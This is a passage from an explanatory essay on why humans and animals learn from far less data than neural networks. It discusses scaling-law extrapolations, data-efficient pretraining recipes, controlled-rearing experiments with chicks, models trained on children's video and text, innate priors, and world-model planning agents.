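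Applying the formula to a brain also means extrapolating far beyond the models it was fitted to. Those models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens, which they generally saw once. A brain with 150 trillion synapses has about 9,000 times as many synapses as the largest model has parameters, and 200 million words is a 25th of the smallest corpus. If we put the brain's numbers in anyway, the corrected formula gives a loss of 3.74, and almost all of the loss above *E* is due to a shortage of text. A network with 54 million parameters would reach the same loss after 1.4 billion tokens. That network would be less than half the size of the smallest GPT-2, and its writing would be easy to tell from an adult's.

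Patel would take this as a sign that people are on a different scaling curve, and they may be. But it could also mean that the formula fails this far outside its range, or that people learn a great deal from things other than words. His argument does refute the simplest case for scaling, that current recipes will reach human efficiency if developers just add parameters. It doesn't settle how much a model could learn from the same text with a different recipe.

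### Getting more out of the same text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how best to train a language model when data are scarce and computing power is unlimited. Developers may soon be in that position, since the computation they use for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the stock of web text grows about 3%. Most of the experiments used 200 million tokens of web text, which is close to the number of words a person encounters by adulthood.

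The standard approach soon stopped working. Training on the same text repeatedly helped at first, but then the models began to overfit: they memorised the training text and got worse at predicting other text. Larger networks also overfit, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The Chinchilla formula can't account for this result, because it assumes that adding parameters never makes a model worse.

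The team fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so that only connections the data keep reinforcing stay large. The best value for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. The team also retuned the number of passes and the step size for each network. With these changes, larger networks did better again, and their loss followed the curve 3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02, where *N* is the number of parameters in billions.

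On size alone, this curve supports Patel. The exponent is three times Chinchilla's, so a larger network helps sooner, but the benefit also levels off sooner. At 1.4 billion parameters the size term is only 0.035, so an infinitely large network would do hardly any better.

The team got the loss below 3.43 by averaging the predictions of several networks trained on the same text, each with different random starting weights and a different order of documents. Together, three networks of 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the team had projected for a single network of infinite size. With unlimited networks, the projected loss fell to 3.34, and to 3.27 when each network trained for longer with less weight decay. One explanation, taken from earlier theoretical work, is that text often contains several clues, any one of which is enough for a good prediction. A single network tends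 to learn to use one clue, and separately trained networks learn to use different ones.

Kim and colleagues estimated how well their new training recipe would do if both the size and the number of networks grew without limit. The standard recipe, at its own limit, would need 5.17 times as much data to do equally well. Both limits are extrapolated from quite small networks. Their fits suggest that the advantage persists with larger corpora. If it stays near fivefold, the new recipe reduces the data needed by a roughly constant factor without making the learning curve steeper.

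I think their next step is more revealing than the headline number would suggest to anyone who sees the gap as a matter of size.

Researchers trained one network of 300 million parameters to imitate the combined predictions of eight, a technique called distillation. The single network kept 83% of the improvement that came from combining the eight, and its loss was lower than the loss projected for an infinitely large network. A small network could therefore represent the better solution, but ordinary training on the same 200 million tokens did not find it. Even a network that learned from a teacher of its own size improved.

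Kim and colleagues found a larger saving in data when they gave a trained model further training on mathematical text. A group of networks trained on 4 billion tokens, repeated several times, outperformed the usual method on the full 73 billion, which the researchers count as a 17.5-fold saving.

If we multiply the fivefold saving by the savings in the table, the ratio of 160,000 falls to between about 170 and 4,300. This probably overstates the reduction, because the savings overlap. The Chinchilla formula is based on the assumption that a larger network never does worse, and one effect of the new recipe is to make that assumption true. On the other hand, the ratio of 160,000 doesn't account for the model's wider range of skills, which could explain a remaining ratio of a few hundred.

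### Synthetic text and better text

Developers can also use computation to produce new training material. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, software finds pairs of similar documents in the corpus. A model learns to write the second document in each pair from the first, then generates new documents from the whole corpus. To do this well, the model has to identify a document's subject and treat it from another angle. Ordinary training makes no direct use of links between documents.

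Yang and colleagues tested the method on models of 3 and 6 billion parameters, with up to a trillion training tokens. It worked better than simply repeating the original text, and it achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much original text. If accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling of data, 60% of that improvement is equivalent to having about six times as much original text (20^0.6).

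Lee and colleagues (2026) went further and first trained a network on data that contained no language. They used neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. Every training sequence followed a different, randomly chosen rule, so the network could predict the next step only by inferring the rule from the earlier steps. The team discarded sequences that were too regular or too chaotic. After about 160 million tokens, the network moved on to ordinary text, where it learned 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from random weights. It also did better than a network first trained on ten times as much web text.

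Most of this benefit disappeared when the team reset the network's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. Training on the grids had apparently given the network a general tendency to infer rules from its input. This prior came from a computer simulation, without any human data. The speed-up is small compared with the human lead, but it shows that gradient descent needs less text when it starts from better weights.

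Past gains suggest that better training recipes have helped less than better data. Patel and Han paired each year's public training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text corpus, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Open models also trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can collect training data by querying a company's model but can't copy its training tricks that way, so Patel takes this short lag as a hint that data drive most of the progress.

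But Patel and Han measured computation, not the number of examples. They also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large networks, and that better models helped mainly by making very large training runs possible. For most of those years fresh web text was easy to get, so developers had little reason to look for recipes that needed less of it.

Repeated text can replace fresh text only up to a point. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a corpus lower the loss almost as much as new text would. Very strict filtering leaves so little text that a developer needs dozens of passes over it, and Patel and Han cite 2026 results in which training this way did worse than training on a larger corpus of lower average quality.

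### OpenAI's falling loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. The measure is log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this is the same average of −log *p* that appears in the Chinchilla formula.

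GPT-3.5 had a next-token prediction loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). An unreleased model has reached 0.732, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). From GPT-3.5 to the unreleased model, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 48%.

Most of the improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham at the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the released models' scores. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

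The chart plots the models by release date, so the acceleration is a gain per year, not per token or per unit of computation. It may not reflect a large gain in learning efficiency. Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against training computation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published a falling loss curve for Anthropic's models, but it also plots loss over time.

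Several causes could produce such a bend. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of research and unused computing power at once. If so, the company was catching up, and its models may have needed as much data as before. A larger share of code in the training text would also lower the loss on a test made of code.

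The way progress was measured may partly explain the bend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress made in those years. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test sample is small. Mowshowitz still doubts that the bend is an artefact.

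The record offers some evidence that gradient-based pretraining has not levelled off. By Mowshowitz's reading, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A curve fitted to those models might have suggested a floor not far below 0.9, but the losses of the next few models fell below that floor.

Loss is also a poor guide to ability. OpenAI's models became able to transform work in mathematics and cybersecurity once their loss fell below 0.8, and at about 0.76 they began to produce new mathematical results steadily. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is another reason not to assume that a model that reaches the same loss with less data has also reached the same skill.

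### Gwern's hypothesis

Gwern's proposal departs furthest from current practice. Language models know a great deal but make stupid mistakes, whereas people forget most of what they read but can apply what they understand to new cases. Gwern suggests that this difference comes from how the two are trained. Developers use networks that are small for the amount of text they are trained on. On this hypothesis, a brain is an enormous network that learns in very large steps from a small, varied and heavily filtered set of experiences.

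The size of the steps in gradient descent affects which solution the network reaches. If we picture the loss as the height of a landscape and the network's weights as a position on it, gradient descent moves the network downhill. With small steps, the network may settle in a narrow valley near its starting point, where it fits the training examples but does badly on anything else. A large step overshoots a narrow valley and lands the network somewhere else, which Gwern calls catapulting. Only a broad valley can hold a network that moves in large steps, and solutions in broad valleys tend to work better on new data.

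A network trained this way would perform badly until late in training and would memorise little. Gwern compares this to people, who develop slowly and remember almost nothing of their early childhood. The hypothesis would also explain why the brain is so large. GPT-3 had about a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, yet it seems to contain more than a thousandth as much knowledge as a person. Children can also recover remarkably well after losing half of the brain. Both observations are less puzzling if most synapses help the brain generalise rather than store facts.

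Gwern arrived at this explanation partly by rejecting others. One was that children need less data because they can choose what to learn. In theory, a learner that always picks the most informative example needs far less data, but real children will watch the same video hundreds of times. Gwern reports spending weeks as a child running Mario into the first pit of a video game to hear the sound it made, which can't have been very informative after the first few times.

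The hypothesis has little direct support so far, and Gwern rates it "unlikely". The proposed test is to train networks with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, using a learning rate that repeatedly rises to high values, and then evaluate them on arithmetic, small images, and inputs designed to cause errors.

Kim and colleagues' experiments give mixed evidence. Very large networks benefited from much stronger regularisation (methods such as weight decay that discourage memorising), which fits the general idea. But the best step size fell from 0.003 to 0.001 as the networks grew, and extra size brought little further benefit by 1.4 billion parameters. Those networks had at most 7 parameters per token, whereas a brain has about 750,000 synapses for each word it encounters. The team also chose its settings to minimise loss on web text, and a network that does not memorise might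 score badly on that measure while reasoning better.

If Gwern's recipe worked, Patel would be right that people are on a different scaling curve from today's models. The gap would still be one of degree, because developers could reach that curve by using gradient descent on a much larger network with larger steps.

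## What happens when machines learn from the same experience as animals and children?

Developers usually test new training recipes on web text, which animals don't learn from. A cleaner comparison gives machines and animals the same experience and then the same test. As Garimella, Pak and colleagues explain in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (2024), a learner's performance depends on both its learning algorithm and its training data, so when two learners have had different data, a difference in performance could come from either. Pak, Lee and colleagues note in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) that almost every comparison of animals and machines has had this problem.

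When a machine and an animal learn from the same data, any remaining difference in what they learn comes from the learners, though not necessarily from their learning rules. A machine's success is easier to interpret than its failure because it shows that the experience contained enough information for a network trained by gradient descent to learn the skill, however the animal's brain uses that experience.

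### Newborn chicks

Chicks can walk and feed themselves on the day they hatch, so researchers can raise them alone and control everything they see. In an experiment that Justin Wood published in 2013, 35 chicks hatched in darkness and then lived in chambers where two of the walls were screens. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one on a screen, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Chicks imprint on such an object and try to stay close to it. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object and the other showed an unfamiliar one, from 12 ranges of viewing angle, 11 of which were new. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time beside the familiar object.

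Telling the two objects apart from new angles is hard because turning one can change the image more than swapping it for the other. In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) report that the chicks scored 79% from the familiar angle and 69% from new ones, where guessing would give 50%.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine. A simulated chick wandered, turned its head, and recorded 80,000 small images in each of four versions of the chamber. The team used the images to train vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Engineers think these networks need an especially large amount of data because they start with no assumptions about how the parts of an image fit together.

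The networks had no labels to learn from. Their training signal came from time, since images taken within 300 milliseconds of each other probably show the same thing. For the image at time *t*, the error was

−log [(e^(*s*(*t*, *t*+1)/0.5) + e^(*s*(*t*, *t*+2)/0.5)) / Σ e^(*s*(*t*, *k*)/0.5)],

where *s* measures how similarly the network represents two images, and the sum runs over all the other images *k* in the batch. Gradient descent lowers this error by making the network's representations of neighbouring frames more alike and pushing the rest apart.

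After training, the team froze the networks and fitted a simple classifier to their output, using labelled images of both objects. With labels for 11 of the 12 viewing ranges, the networks recognised the object from the twelfth at least as well as the chicks did. With labels for only one range, they still matched the chicks. Larger networks didn't need more images than smaller ones. Pandey and colleagues concluded that transformers need no more data than newborn chicks.

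The chicks, however, never had labels, so the team ran another version in which the network learned to reconstruct images of its own object. A trial counted as correct if the network reconstructed that object better than the unfamiliar one. The network scored 62.1%, clearly above chance but below the chicks' average of about 70%.

The follow-up, *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024), shows how much the labelled test overstates a network's ability. It also used convolutional networks, which are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together.

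| Learner | Labels used in the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chicks, averaged over all 12 viewing ranges | None | About 70% |
| Trained vision transformer | None | 62.1% |
| 4-layer convolutional network, untrained | 11 ranges | 52.5% |
| The same design, trained on time | 11 ranges | 77.2% |
| 10-layer convolutional network, untrained | 11 ranges | 60.1% |
| The same design, after its best training | 11 ranges | 88.9% |
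| 34-layer convolutional network, untrained | 11 ranges | 76.1% |

A large network with random weights scores higher than the chicks on this test without having learned anything from the chamber, so a high score alone is weak evidence of learning. The four-layer network is better evidence because it began near chance and gained 25 points, almost all of which must have come from images of a single object. The networks that learned from time also tended to fail at the same angles as the chicks. Most of them matched the average chick about as closely as one chick matches the others.

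It is harder to say whether the chick and the network had the same amount of data. If a chick takes in ten images a second and sleeps half the time, it sees about 3 million in its first week, 38 times as many as the network was given. The rate of ten a second is a rough guess based on a brain rhythm, however. The vision transformers also went through their images 100 times, which makes 8 million presentations, nearly three times the chick's total. Byrnes, who counts imagined practice as practice, would presumably use the 8 million figure. A factor of three is still much smaller than the ratios for language and driving.

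### A new background

Garimella and colleagues used an experiment in which other chicks spent five days with one object turning in front of one background picture. The chicks then had to choose between that object and an unfamiliar one, with the backgrounds swapped or replaced. They recognised their object against every background, which machines could not do.

The artificial chicks in this study could move around their virtual chamber and learned by reinforcement. Their reward at each moment was the share of their field of view that the object filled. Nearly all of them learned to approach it. But the basic agents had learned the object and its background as one thing, so they chose at random when both objects appeared on the familiar background or both on a new one.

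The agents did no better with larger networks, a filter that responds to changes in brightness as a retina does, a form of short-term memory, or ten times as much training. The researchers also gave them vision networks that other developers had trained on huge collections of images. One of these networks, Segment Anything, is designed to pick out objects. Parts of the networks did separate the object from the background, but the agents still failed. The researchers suspect that the agents had difficulty selecting which features to use.

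This is good evidence that the learners differ, but it reveals little about the learning rule. The object and the background always appeared together in training, so the reward favoured neither interpretation. A chick that gets the right answer must have some prior that favours objects. The researchers suggest that this prior relies on motion, since an object moves separately from its background. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, found another sign of such priors. Chicks raised in a world where no object ever hid another still passed tests of object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object continues to exist. A gradient-trained network with the same priors might pass too, and the researchers acknowledge that they tried only a limited number of designs.

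### Movement and eyes

In the most recent of these studies, *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) asked what makes a chick's experience so useful. Chicks raised in a chamber with one object can recognise things by shape. The team trained transformers on simulated views from such a chamber and then showed them new objects. The networks grouped the objects by colour before training, but after 80,000 images, all but the smallest network grouped them by shape.

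The team then altered the experience. When they put the same images in random order, the transformers did not learn shape. When they kept the simulated chick's head still, or made the chick jump from place to place, most of the transformers learned shape only partly. For one network size, the team trained ten extra copies in each of two conditions. Nine learned shape when the chick could move freely, but four did when it could only jump from side to side.

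Convolutional networks still worked under nearly all of these restrictions, but not when the order was random. Both kinds of network used the same time-based error, so the convolutional design made up for the missing views. In this small, controlled case, a prior replaced data within gradient-based training.

To learn shape, the transformers also needed software to randomly change or remove the colours in the training images. When the team instead passed video through an artificial retina that registered colour only in a small central area, roughly as human eyes do, the larger networks learned shape without those changes. So a camera in the same place as an animal's eye doesn't give a network quite the same experience, because the eye has already changed the image in useful ways.

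### A child's view

Researchers can't raise a child in a chamber, but they can record what a child sees with a wearable camera. Networks trained on such recordings used to do much worse than similar networks trained on carefully selected photographs, possibly because home video is blurry and shows the same few rooms. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (April 2026), Aw, Kotar and colleagues reported a network that learns far better from such recordings. A world model is a learned predictor of what happens next, and "zero-shot" means that it performs a task without training examples of that task.

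The network learns from pairs of video frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. Software cuts each frame into 1,024 square patches. The network receives the whole first frame and a random 10% of the patches from the second, and must predict the rest. Gradient descent then reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels. The first frame already shows what everything looks like, so the few patches from the second mainly help the network work out what has moved. This pushes it to represent appearance and motion separately.

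The researchers then obtain other information by making a small change to the input and comparing the predictions:

- For motion, they put a white dot on a point in the first frame and find where the dot appears in the predicted second frame.
- For depth, they do the same with images from a left and a right camera, where nearer points shift further.
- To find an object's outline, they move one patch of it and see which other pixels move too in the prediction.
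- For simple physics, they reveal where a hand has moved and let the network predict what happens to the objects around it.

The main training set was 868 hours of video from 34 young children, or about three months of waking life. Training used roughly 950 hours' worth of frames, so the network saw the video about once. On motion in real videos, it was competitive with systems trained on labelled examples, and it was slightly worse than them on synthetic videos. It judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy. Its object outlines were about as good as those of a standard system trained on a large labelled collection, but not as good as the best system's. It scored close to 100% on most of the physics tests, such as whether a push passes from one object to another.

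The team repeated the training with 132 hours, or 13 days of waking life, from one child recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. Most scores hardly changed. At the standard training length, the network would go through a recording this short about seven times, so the team also trained a version in a single pass. This version went through the clips in order of the child's age, shuffled only within windows of up to a day, and did about as well.

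Infants can see depth with two eyes within their first few months, and by four months they have been awake for about 1,200 hours. So the network doesn't seem to need more visual experience than a child to learn these basic skills. The comparison is indirect, because Aw and colleagues didn't test any children. They compared the network with other software and assumed that people would score nearly perfectly. The physics test was also lenient. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real second frame than to the first, so a blurry prediction in the right direction could pass.

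Comparing machines with each other may be more informative here. V-JEPA 2, a video network from an earlier project, learns by predicting abstract features of hidden regions. When the team trained it on the same 868 hours of video, it did clearly worse on the physics tests, although it did well when trained on its usual, much larger dataset. A version of the team's own network that hid equal shares of both frames also did substantially worse. All of these networks learned by gradient descent. The large differences in what they learned from a child's video came from what they had to predict and how the researchers read out the answers. This suggests that earlier failures on such recordings are weak evidence against gradient descent.

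But people chose the prediction task and wrote the procedures with the dots and moved patches. When the researchers replaced those procedures with a simpler one that matches similar-looking patches, the smaller network's accuracy on depth fell from 94.2% to 87.2%, and its outlines also got worse. No engineer writes such procedures for a child. The researchers suggest that evolution may have supplied them as fixed circuits, while everything the child knows about particular objects comes from experience. If they are right, the network matches the child's data only because its designers supplied some of what evolution gives children.

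The child also helped by choosing where the camera pointed. The recording therefore reflects what a curious toddler found worth looking at, and the network benefits from those choices without having to decide where to look.

The tests also leave out much of what small children understand about objects. The researchers didn't test object permanence, since a network that processes only two frames keeps no record of an object that disappeared earlier. The main tests didn't cover mass either, because the hand in the videos moves an object however heavy it is. The network learns no names or categories, so it can outline a cup but can't identify it as a cup.

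### Language on a child's budget

The BabyLM Challenge applies the same idea to language. Since 2023, researchers have competed to train the best language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The larger limit is close to what a person might encounter in their first 13 years, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*. At Frank's rate of a million words a month, a child in a talkative home would reach 100 million words at about age eight.

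The match is looser than in the chick experiments. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the current rules, which let a model go through its text ten times with no limit on computing power, so a model in the larger track can process a billion words. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the first corpus was language a child might encounter, and the rest included Wikipedia. The second corpus raised the child-oriented share to 70%.

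Models trained on small amounts of text do surprisingly well on the contest's own tests. One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, and the model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical one. The winning models of 2023 outperformed models trained on trillions of words. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) reports that a model called GPT-BERT won both text tracks in 2024. GPT-BERT learned both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks using the words on either side. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was also trained to fill in blanks, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training.

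The organisers' report, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025), concludes that new designs and training objectives tend to do best, and that more computation doesn't reliably produce a better model. Changing the prediction task also made a large difference in the video results. Entries beat the organisers' baseline models in the 10-million-word track and in a new track where a small model learns from a larger one's feedback. The feedback track is a less fair comparison with children, because the larger model may have learned from far more text than any child's parents have.

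The models still fall short of children in pragmatics, the skill of working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. A study in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* found that models trained on up to 100 million tokens did better at this than models trained on up to 10 million, but worse than children. Full-sized language models also did better than the small ones, so enough text can teach a good deal of pragmatics. Children learn what people mean while looking at them, wanting things from them and being misunderstood, and the models' training text doesn't provide that experience. The models may therefore do worse as much because they lack this experience as because they are worse learners.

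Grammar and pragmatics are also only a small part of what a 13-year-old can do with language. A high score on sentence pairs is weak evidence that a BabyLM model could follow a long argument or learn a new board game, as Frank's schoolchildren do. The contest was also limited to English until recently, but *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announces a round that includes other languages.

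### The same examples for people and transformers

In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (2025), Jacques Pesnot Lerousseau and Christopher Summerfield gave more than 500 people and a set of transformers the same rule-learning task, a narrower match than a whole upbringing. They varied how often examples repeated and how varied the examples were. A learner could succeed by remembering earlier examples (in-weights learning, for a transformer) or by working out the rule from the sequence in front of it (in-context learning).

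People and transformers responded to the mix of repeated and varied examples in very similar ways. Both tended to rely on memory when examples were repeated and to infer the rule when they varied, and both could do the two together when the mixture was balanced. This counts against the idea that transformers respond to data in an entirely different way from people, though it doesn't show that the two use the same mechanism.

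People learned better when the varied examples came early, but transformers didn't. Similarly, many BabyLM teams have tried presenting text in a planned order, such as from easy to hard, but the most effective entries changed the architecture or the training objective instead. If people benefit more from well-ordered lessons, that could explain part of their advantage in school subjects, where teachers choose the order with care. However, the people in the experiment had spent years at school learning to look for rules, so their advantage may have come from that experience rather than from a different way of learning.

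## How much of the difference comes from innate structure, drives and planning?

A person's preparation includes school, infancy and some 500 million years in which evolution shaped nervous systems. Defenders of gradient descent often count all of this as the animal's pretraining. On that view, a newborn is more like a trained model than a network with random weights, and a fair comparison would set the model's trillions of tokens against the whole history of the species.

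Biology gives this view some support. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome rather than acquired through clever learning of any sort. Animals start life with highly structured brain connections, which let them do some things at once and learn others very quickly. Some behaviours appear before an animal has had time to learn much. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out that spiders build webs and whales swim soon after birth, and *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of newly hatched turtles heading for the sea.

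### What fits in a genome

Pretraining produces a full set of trained weights, but a genome is far too small to hold the equivalent for a brain. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes. Storing the strengths of 150 trillion synapses at four bits each would take 75 terabytes, 100,000 times as much, and only part of the genome deals with the brain.

The forum post *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* compared ChatGPT's training to evolution, and a single conversation with ChatGPT to a human life. One reader objected that, given the size of the genome, about 99.9% of the information in a person's synapses must come from that person's own experience. The author eventually withdrew most of the post, but kept the reservation that a short program can produce something much longer than itself. The author guessed that 10 megabytes of compressed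 code would be more than enough to automate a person, if anyone knew what to write.

Another reader suggested a better analogy, in which evolution corresponds to the researchers who design a training procedure, and DNA to the training code. The sizes fit this fairly well. The genome is bigger than a training script but much too small to be a trained model. The code that defines a network's design takes up only kilobytes, while DeepSeek's larger V4 model would take up 800 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, about a thousand times as much as the genome.

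The genome's 750 megabytes could specify wiring rules. If the brain had 3,000 kinds of nerve cell, a table of how strongly each kind tends to connect to every other would have 9 million entries. At one byte each, the table would fill 9 megabytes, about 1% of the genome, yet it would give every synapse in the brain a starting strength. Zador calls this compression the genomic bottleneck. Shuvaev and colleagues built an artificial version, in which a small network stands in for the genome. It receives labels for two units in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

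A prior's size in bits is therefore a poor guide to how much data it saves. The cellular automata that sped up language learning in Lee and colleagues' experiment came from a very short program. The capacity argument rules out the idea that most of what people know comes from evolution, but people could still inherit a starting point that lets them learn everything afterwards from much less data.

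### Drives

A genome can also specify what an animal should want. Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed in 2016 that the brain optimises many cost functions (measures of error or reward), which differ between brain areas and change as the animal develops. A cost function can be very short because it only has to identify success. The brain then learns how to achieve it.

A genome can't easily refer to things the animal hasn't learned about yet. Infants benefit from watching hands, for example, but hands look different from every angle. One solution is a cruder rule, such as attending to whatever sets a motionless object moving. In an infant's surroundings that is nearly always a hand, so an infant following the rule can learn what hands look like. A later rule could use this knowledge to direct the infant's attention to where the hand's owner is looking.

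Language models have much simpler objectives than animals do. They are trained first to predict the next token and then to get good grades for finished work. Animals have to balance feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating, and The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* says that nobody fully understands how they do it. But a reward function is an input to gradient descent, not an alternative to it, so a developer who knew the brain's rewards could write them into a training program.

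Useful drives may be hard to find. Evolution selected animals' reward functions over a great many lifetimes, and researchers who add a drive because it sounds sensible may gain little from it. Curiosity is an obvious candidate, but it hasn't been enough to make machines play video games like people.

### Games without the familiar cues

In a 2018 experiment described in the LessWrong essay, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much people rely on priors by removing the cues that players normally use in a simple platform game. One version replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks. Others used background textures to hide which surfaces a player could stand on, made things that worked alike look different, or rotated the game 90 degrees so that gravity pulled sideways.

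Individually, most of these changes slowed people down substantially. When the team masked the main object cues together, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. They explored almost at random, and many said they had fallen back on memorising sequences of moves. A reinforcement learning agent with a built-in reward for curiosity, tested on a smaller game of the same type, was barely affected when the team hid what the objects were or which surfaces it could use, because it had never used that information. It did get slower when similar things no longer looked alike.

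The cues gave the human players more than a tenfold advantage. AlphaStar's disadvantage was still a factor of about 1,000 after a generous correction, so priors of this sort would have to help much more in StarCraft to explain all of it. They might do so. Even in the hardest version of the game, people could still see edges and shapes, steer a character, and assume that objects continue to exist. Experimenters can't remove these abilities and assumptions from an adult, so the tenfold figure is a lower bound on how much people's priors help them.

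Pedro Tsividis and colleagues (2021) gave a program humanlike assumptions about games: they contain several kinds of objects, some objects pursue goals, and things happen when objects touch. The program inferred the specific rules that best explained what it had seen, sought out collisions it hadn't tried, and planned its moves in a simulation built from those rules. On 90 games in the style of old Atari titles, it learned about as quickly as people did, within minutes of play.

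Readers of the LessWrong essay disagreed about what this result means. One pointed out that the program isn't a deep network, so we can't learn anything about deep learning from it. Another replied that it shows how much of human efficiency comes from priors, since a known inference method matched people once it had them. Both have a point. The program makes it less likely that fast learning needs some undiscovered learning rule. But its designers wrote the assumptions by hand and gave it a list of objects, whereas a person sees only the screen. The result doesn't show whether a network could learn such assumptions through gradient descent.

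### Practising inside a world model

People also plan. A world model lets a machine do the same, by trying out actions in its own predictions before, or instead of, trying them in reality. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program, uses one to learn Atari games from very little play:

1. The program plays for a while and stores what it saw, what it did and what it scored.
2. Gradient descent trains a network on these records to compress each screen into a short description, and to predict from this description and an action what the next description and the reward will be. The network also learns to estimate how well the game is going and which moves look promising.
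3. Before each move, the program samples some candidate actions and follows them forward in the model. It drops the weaker half and spends its remaining effort on the rest. With eight candidates and 24 simulated tries, for example, it could try all eight once, the best four twice more each, and the best two four more times each.
4. The action that wins this search is usually better than the network's first guess, so gradient descent trains the network to pick it straight away next time.
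5. The program also goes back over old records with its improved model, and gets new lessons out of them without playing any more.

The program gets 100,000 decisions per game, which is about two hours of play. Researchers score the result as (program − random play)/(human − random play), so a score of 1 equals the human reference. EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43 across 26 games, with a median of 1.29. A few extremely high scores raise the average a lot, and the program scored below the human on 11 games.

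The LessWrong essay reports that programs of this kind do especially badly when rewards are rare and a player has to explore for a long time to find one. A human player's assumptions should help most in these cases. Someone who sees a key and a locked door knows what to try, but a program that starts with no knowledge has to discover the connection by chance before it can plan.

In 2025, Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap introduced Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft without interacting with the game during training. Its world model learned from 2,500 hours of recorded play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The rewards came from notes in the recordings that marked events such as obtaining an item. The agent then practised entirely inside the model's predictions, and became the first to obtain diamonds in Minecraft this way. An earlier system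 that imitated players used 100 times as much data and did considerably worse. The world model still worked when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' actions, which matters because most video has no such labels.

These results are less impressive than they may seem. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in fewer than 1% of its attempts. It also learned from 2,500 hours of play by people who already knew the game. That is about five months of waking life, far more than a child needs to learn to play.

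Byrnes's objection to AlphaZero also applies here. Most of the practice happens in simulation rather than in the real game, so a count of real experience misses it. One reader asked whether people might also learn this way, through unconscious simulations that run much faster than life, but Byrnes doesn't find that plausible. If he is right, a program that needs only as many hours of real play as a person because it also practices for years in simulation has matched the person's result without learning the way a person does.

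The essay accepts that such programs learn from little data by using a lot of computation. This doesn't necessarily make them unlike brains, which probably have far more computation available per word than a language model uses per token. Still, the objection is a good one against the claim that learning an Atari game from two hours of play proves a machine now learns like a person.

Planning a given distance ahead also takes much more computation if the planner has to imagine every step. A person planning a journey thinks about catching the train, not about each step to the station. The reader who asked about unconscious simulations calls this temporal abstraction, and thinks EfficientZero's design comes closest to it, though not very close.

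Developers have so far made little use of rehearsal in a learned model when training language models. Reinforcement learning for these models mostly scores attempts at real tasks. According to the essay, this is because developers have concentrated on mathematics and code, where running the real check is cheaper than predicting the outcome. That reason is commercial, so it is little evidence of what would happen if they tried rehearsal.

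### A mouse in a maze

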